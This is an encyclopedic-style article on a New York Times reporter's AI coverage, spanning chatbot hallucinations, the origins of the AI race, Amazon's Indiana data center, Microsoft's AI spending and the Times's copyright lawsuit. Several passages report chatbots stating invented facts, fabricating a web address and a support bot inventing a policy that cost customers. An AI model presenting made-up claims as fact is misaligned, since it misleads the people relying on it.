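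On 1 May 2023, Weise and her Times colleague Cade Metz published *When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate*, which reported how chatbots responded when asked for the date the newspaper first wrote about "artificial intelligence" (Weise and Metz, 2023). A chatbot hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact.

ChatGPT dated the Times's first article on "artificial intelligence" to 10 July 1956. It supplied a headline about machines that would learn and solve problems, and said the article covered a conference at Dartmouth College. No such article existed, though the conference did take place. Bard and Bing also repeatedly gave false answers, and Bing supported one with a realistic-looking address on the Times's website. The Times covered thinking machines in the 1930s but first printed the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1963.

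The question was clever because the Times could check the answer in its own archive, which most readers could not do. It was also very hard for a system without access to that archive. The best response was probably to admit ignorance, and ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version, consistently avoided answering. One question is not enough to measure how often chatbots go wrong.

Weise and Metz attributed the errors to how large language models work. A model learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to guess the next word, like a powerful autocomplete. It repeats falsehoods from that text. It also combines patterns in new ways, so even a model that had learned only from accurate text could produce something false. The same question can get different answers, which makes errors harder to find and fix. They quoted an internal Microsoft document that described the new systems as "built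 to be persuasive, not truthful".

Microsoft's main remedy was to run an ordinary internet search on the user's question and add the results to the query before the chatbot answered. It also used GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing's chatbot, to compare answers with the underlying data. Sarah Bird, a leader of its responsible AI work, said the company did not check answers in real time and examined only a small portion afterwards. Google said it used similar methods, and that it had released Bard as an experiment to be open about its limits. OpenAI had pointed out that, as chatbots improve, people who find them reliable on subjects they know may stop checking them on others.

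The New York Times made a small correction to the article within a month. The article's second example was ChatGPT's description of how James Joyce first met Lenin, and the original text stated that there was no evidence they had ever met. The newspaper changed this to "an encounter that has never been confirmed" and added "definitive statements on uncertain history" to its description of the problem.

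### The 2025 follow-up

Metz and Weise returned to the subject on 5 May 2025 in The New York Times' *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse*. They opened with a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes a tool for programmers. The bot had wrongly told customers that there was a new limit on how many computers they could use, and some cancelled their accounts before the chief executive corrected the error. The April 2023 article had not included an example of small but definite harm like this.

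They claimed more broadly that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, made more factual errors than earlier models. *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), the full text in The Star, reports that OpenAI's o3 model hallucinated 33 percent of the time on the company's test of questions about public figures, more than twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. On a test of more general questions, the rate rose less, from 44 percent for o1 to 51 percent for o3, and o4-mini reached 79 percent.

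Vectara, a start-up that has tracked chatbot errors since 2023, asked the models to summarise news articles. o3 invented something in only 6.8 percent of these summaries. Its error rate was therefore about 7 or 51 percent depending on the task, so an ordinary user cannot infer from either number how often to expect a false answer. The results of all the tests moved in the direction Metz and Weise described, and systems from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed the same trend.

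OpenAI said that hallucinations were "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and that it was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) quoted a proponent of faster adoption who disputed the idea that smarter models hallucinate more. He said that such a model makes many guesses on the way to an answer and so takes "more swings at the plate". His argument explains the rise more than it refutes it, and Metz and Weise had themselves reported that errors can build up as a model works through its steps.

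The headline soon became dated. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-5, was "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than earlier ones. Shao notes this change but cautions that performance remained uneven across tasks. The following spring, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) described systems that were more accurate but still sometimes wrong, and whose polished answers encouraged people to trust them.

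The Times itself printed an AI-generated summary of a politician's views as a quotation in an article about Canadian politics. The reporter had used an AI tool that presented the summary as a quotation, according to an editors' note reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI.

### The fear behind the race

In December 2023 Weise co-wrote *Ego, fear and money*, a longer history of how the race began, with Metz, Nico Grant and Mike Isaac (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). They interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. The article focuses on the paradox that many of the people who said they were most worried about AI were also among the most determined to build it.

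They traced this back to DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis founded with two colleagues in 2010. The founders believed they understood the dangers and could protect the world from them. Hassabis won over Elon Musk by suggesting that intelligent machines might follow humanity to Mars and destroy it there, and Musk invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. When Google bought the company for $650 million, the founders insisted on a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee their most advanced work. Musk lost his stake and his influence in the sale.

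At his birthday party in July 2015, Musk argued about the future of AI with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life. Convinced that Page was wrong, and angry at losing DeepMind, Musk helped to found OpenAI later that year. He left in 2018 after failing to take control of it. OpenAI then needed money quickly and got $1 billion from Microsoft.

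The deal worried Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models and thought the company was becoming too commercial. He and other researchers tried to persuade the board to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. When that failed, they left, and in 2021 they started Anthropic, which they meant to run under very tight controls. Two years later, Anthropic had accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. People who distrusted one group of AI builders kept forming another, and each group ended up relying on a large technology company for money.

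Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, told the reporters that he saw no contradiction, because the aim was to limit the downsides of AI, not to stop it. He has a point, since anyone who thinks the technology will arrive anyway has a reason to want careful people to lead its development. But Musk and Amodei could reason the same way about their own companies, so the argument gave more people a reason to join the race without giving anyone a reason to leave it.

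Fear explains the founders' actions better than those of the large companies that paid them. In 2012, three years before the quarrel at the party, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid for Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two of his students. Google won at $44 million. The companies seem to have wanted the talent for ordinary business reasons. The story of the founders also depends heavily on the memories of people who had since fallen out. Musk no longer spoke to Page or Altman.

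The Microsoft chapters add to what Grant and Weise had reported in April. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had doubted that language models could work and wanted to see one pass an advanced biology test. On 24 August 2022 OpenAI's staff brought GPT-4 to his house on Lake Washington, where it got 59 of 60 questions right while Nadella and other executives watched. By October, a month before the public saw ChatGPT, Microsoft was adding the technology to Bing and its other online services.

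### Weise's shared bylines on AI

Five articles on AI carry Weise's name together with a colleague's.

| Date | Article | Shared with |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | "In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution" | Nico Grant |
| 1 May 2023 | "When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate" | Cade Metz |
| December 2023 | "Ego, Fear and Money" | Cade Metz, Nico Grant, Mike Isaac |
| 5 May 2025 | "A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse" | Cade Metz |
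| June 2025 | "At Amazon's Biggest Data Center, Everything Is Supersized for A.I." | Cade Metz |

Metz shares the byline on four of the five articles, which makes him a frequent co-author on this subject, and he and Weise may have written others together. The bylines do not show who did which part of the reporting. Microsoft was Weise's beat, so she may well have handled much of the Microsoft material, but that is a guess. The only division of labour on record is a credit at the end of the 2023 article on hallucination, which thanks Grant and another colleague, Steve Lohr, for additional reporting.

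By the end of 2023, after Amazon invested in Anthropic, both companies on Weise's beat had put billions into AI. She continued to write about other subjects too. Prowly lists 11 headlines from 2025 under her name, and three of them mention AI. The others are about topics including layoffs and a union contract at Microsoft, Amazon's first internet satellites, and a river treaty between the United States and Canada.

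## Reporting on AI data centers and their cost

By June 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and was building the start-up an enormous computer in New Carlisle, Indiana, west of South Bend. Weise and Metz described the site in *At Amazon’s biggest data center, everything is supersized for AI*. Its 1,200 acres had been an empty cornfield a year earlier and now held seven data centers, each larger than a football stadium.

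Amazon planned about 30 of these buildings, with hundreds of thousands of chips that would work together as one machine. The finished site would use 2.2 gigawatts (2.2 billion watts), which Weise and Metz compared to the needs of a million homes. The comparison probably understates the total, since it works out to 2.2 kilowatts per home, nearly twice what an average American household draws. Meta was building a site of similar size in Louisiana, and OpenAI was building a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas.

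### Why Amazon used its own chips

Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, makes more powerful processors than Amazon does. Amazon expected to make up for this by fitting twice as many of its simpler chips into each building, which it believed would get more computing out of the same amount of electricity.

Part of the expected gain came from cooling. Google, Microsoft and Meta were packing far more powerful chips into their data centers and needed energy-intensive methods to keep them from overheating. Amazon's smaller chips let it blow outside air through the buildings and add municipal water only in hot months, which left more electricity for the chips. Weise and Metz took these claims from Amazon executives and did not report any independent measurements.

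Amazon reached this point almost a decade after it bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015. Annapurna began work on its first AI chip in 2016, but few customers used it. Annapurna developed Trainium 2, the chip for New Carlisle, with Anthropic's engineers. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, told the reporters that so much computing power in one place would let Anthropic train a single AI system on all of it.

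Anthropic soon used the chips mostly to answer users' requests rather than to train models. The New Carlisle site belongs to Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centers. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that the data centers are in Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. By October 2025 Anthropic was running its Claude models on a million Trainium 2 chips there. It trained models on a portion of the chips in the evening and paused the training during the day, when more people were using Claude.

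### Taxes, water and a wetland

Amazon began talking to electric utilities about a site a few months after ChatGPT came out. A subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP) suggested farmland in Indiana that was already zoned for industrial use. More than a dozen Amazon employees had visited by the end of May 2023, and the company owned the land by early 2024. AEP stood to benefit from the suggestion because it would get to sell electricity to a very large customer.

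The Indiana legislature approved a 50-year sales tax break. The Citizens Action Coalition, which campaigns for consumers and the environment, estimated that it could eventually save Amazon about $4 billion. County tax breaks could save Amazon another $4 billion over 35 years. In return, Amazon promised to spend $11 billion on 16 buildings, though by June 2025 it planned almost twice as many. The $8 billion in savings would accumulate over decades and on a much larger site than the original 16 buildings, so it does not represent the public's share of the $11 billion project. The public would lose the full value of the tax breaks only if Amazon would have built there without them.

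The most concrete complaints were about water. Amazon had to drain the wet ground before it could bury cables and other infrastructure, and in one permit application it asked to pump 2.2 million gallons an hour for 730 days. Pumping at that rate around the clock would remove about 38 billion gallons, though Amazon may have pumped far less than it requested. Some neighbors reported dry wells, and state officials were still investigating whether the pumping was to blame when the article appeared.

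Amazon also wanted to build on a 10-acre wetland in the middle of the site, despite vocal local opposition. The company pointed out that the wetland was small and shallow, and not a major nature preserve. Dan Caruso, a retired mail carrier who lives in New Carlisle, answered that "wildlife depends on those wetlands." Amazon still needed permission, and the final number of buildings depended partly on that decision.

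### How much of Indiana's power

AEP told regulators that large new data centers would raise its peak demand in Indiana from about 2.8 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 7 by around 2030. Peak demand is the most electricity that customers draw at any one time. A utility needs enough power plants and lines to meet it, even if demand is much lower for most of the year.

The forecast implies an increase of at least 4.2 gigawatts. Amazon's 2.2 gigawatts would be 52 percent of that, which matches the article's "about half". At full power, the site would draw nearly 80 percent of what all of AEP's Indiana customers drew at the 2024 peak. After the expected growth, it would account for almost a third of the total. Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition said it would be the state's largest power user "by a country mile".

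All this depends on the forecast, which includes data centers that companies may delay or never build. New Carlisle has largely gone to plan so far.

### The site in October 2026

*Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, by the research group Epoch AI, tracks the construction through satellite images, permits and press reports. The group expresses computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work.

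| Date | Buildings running | Power for the computers | H100 equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 megawatts | 300,000 | $15.1 billion |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 megawatts | 471,000 | $23.7 billion |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 megawatts | 686,000 | $34.5 billion |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 megawatts | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,925 megawatts | 1,746,000 | $72.9 billion |

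By October 2026, Amazon had a little over half of the planned site running. The projection of 32 buildings is close to the "around 30" that Weise and Metz reported. Epoch AI counts only the power that goes to the computers, so cooling and electrical losses could plausibly account for most of the gap between its 1.9 gigawatts and the reported 2.2.

Computing capacity should grow faster than power. Epoch AI expects Amazon to fill the last 14 buildings with its newer Trainium 3 chips, and Epoch's figures imply about a third more computing per megawatt in those buildings than in the first 18.

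Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first 16 buildings is about three times the $11 billion that Amazon promised for that number in the tax deal. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the project ran over budget, because Epoch AI's total probably includes the chips, which are a large part of the expense, while Amazon's promise may have covered much less. Epoch AI's estimates come to about $38 million per megawatt on every date, so it seems to have calculated the cost from the power rather than from evidence of what Amazon spent.

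The opening dates are estimates too. Epoch AI generally assumes that a building starts running some months after its roof is finished. It had better evidence in October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud division said in an interview that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the first seven buildings. The 2028 date has the weakest support. Epoch AI reached it by adding 22 months to May 2026, when it says several foundations were visible on the land for the last 14 buildings. But in its entry for 3 June 2026, it describes that land as still bare. If the later entry is right, the site will probably take longer to finish.

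### AI spending in earnings and layoff stories

Data centers also changed how Weise wrote about quarterly results. Prowly lists two of her 2025 headlines on Microsoft's earnings, and both mention AI spending and profit. The spring headline was that the company "Moderates A.I. Spending as Profit Increases 18%", and the July headline was that it "Backs Up A.I. Spending With $27.2 Billion Quarterly Profit". According to the July summary, the results would probably ease investors' worries about whether the investments were paying off. On Amazon, she reported strong retail sales but tighter margins in cloud computing, the business that rents out data centers.

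The Ticker, a student newspaper at Baruch College in New York, cited the Times's report that Microsoft had spent $34.9 billion in the following quarter, 74 percent more than a year earlier. Investors' earlier relief faded, and Microsoft's shares fell 3 percent in after-hours trading.

Microsoft kept raising its spending, which reached $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Channel Dive. Nadella said the company had added nearly a gigawatt of capacity that quarter. That is about as much as Amazon had running at New Carlisle after more than two and a half years of work.

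Thurrott's *Microsoft Earnings Up 18 Percent to $90 Billion* reported that the spending was $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026. The article's growth rates imply that Microsoft spent about $24 billion, or 31 percent of its revenue, in the quarter behind Weise's July 2025 headline, compared with 46 percent a year later. Profit rose by 31 percent over the same year, so Microsoft could afford the increase, but the question Weise had raised now mattered more to investors.

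Layoffs were the other recurring subject. In July 2025 Weise reported that Microsoft would lay off about 9,000 employees, after cutting about 6,000 the quarter before. The summary of her article presents the cuts as a sign of a tightening job market at big technology companies. It does not attribute them to AI software replacing workers or to Microsoft saving on salaries to pay for data centers.

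Amazon's chief executive, Jassy, said in June 2025 that he expected generative AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years, and Amazon cut 16,000 jobs the following January (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the company's message to employees gave different reasons for those cuts: fewer layers of management, more ownership and less bureaucracy (Amazon, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported a narrower round of cuts in July. Jassy's forecast makes it plausible that AI played some part, but it is poor evidence of why particular people lost their jobs.

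Weise's articles from 2026 are difficult to identify from outside the Times. Prowly's list ends in 2025, and outlets that repeat the newspaper's reporting often leave out the reporter's name, as The Ticker did. Reprints, news aggregators and broadcast appearances don't confirm any 2026 article on AI as hers, but that is no reason to think she stopped covering the subject.

### The Times's lawsuit and its licence

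The Times has legal and commercial dealings with the companies Weise covers. In December 2023 it sued Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that they had used millions of its articles to train AI models without permission. In May 2025 it agreed to let Amazon use its articles for AI.

The lawsuit turns on fair use, a rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from articles and do not reproduce them, while the publishers argue that the companies copied their work to build products that compete with it. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case in Manhattan with about a dozen similar ones, to decide the question without a trial. By mid-November he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders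 but had not ruled.

The federal government sided with OpenAI in the Times's copyright lawsuit. The New Indian Express's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026) quotes the Justice Department saying the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm". Graham James, a Times spokesman, replied that the department was supporting "trillion-dollar AI companies" at the expense of American creators.

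The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a position between the two. It argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The distinction matters to newspapers because readers who get the day's news from a chatbot have less reason to visit a newspaper's site.

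Amazon, by contrast, pays to use the Times's journalism. *New york times ai deal amazon* (Roth) reported that the multiyear agreement lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts in products such as its voice assistant, Alexa, and train its models on Times articles. The agreement also covers the sports site The Athletic and, according to *NYT & Amazon announce AI deal* (AI Exec), NYT Cooking. Neither company appears to have ended the agreement. The licence and the lawsuit follow from the same policy, that companies using Times journalism "have to pay us", as Meredith Kopit Levien, the Times's chief executive, said in *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies* (Katz, 2026). *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that the Times joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for such deals, in October 2026.

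The Times also earns money when readers buy products through links in Wirecutter, its review site. In *The Amazon story the media gets paid to tell*, Ecarma (2026) criticised news outlets for promoting Amazon's Black Friday deals through such links while the company's workers were protesting. His complaint was about shopping guides, not Weise or the AI licence.

Times articles about OpenAI and Microsoft normally mention that the newspaper has sued both companies and that they deny the claims. It is less clear whether the newspaper normally discloses its Amazon licence. The San Juan Daily Star's reprint of the New Carlisle article mentions neither the lawsuit nor the licence, but newspapers often trim the articles they reprint, so the original may have had a disclosure.

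No evidence has emerged that either arrangement affected Weise's reporting, and the licence does not appear to have won Amazon gentler treatment. Within weeks of the deal, she and Metz wrote about tax breaks and dry wells, and five months after the deal she published the internal plans for warehouse robots. GeekWire's *New York Times*, a page collecting the site's stories about the newspaper, describes "a widening gap" between Amazon's public messaging and media coverage of automation and jobs.

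Her Microsoft stories also do not show a turn against the company after the Times sued it. Her critical articles on its chatbot appeared in April and May 2023, months before the lawsuit, and her rather favorable earnings story appeared in July 2025, when the case was well under way. These are only a few articles, and outsiders cannot see which stories a newspaper decided not to pursue.
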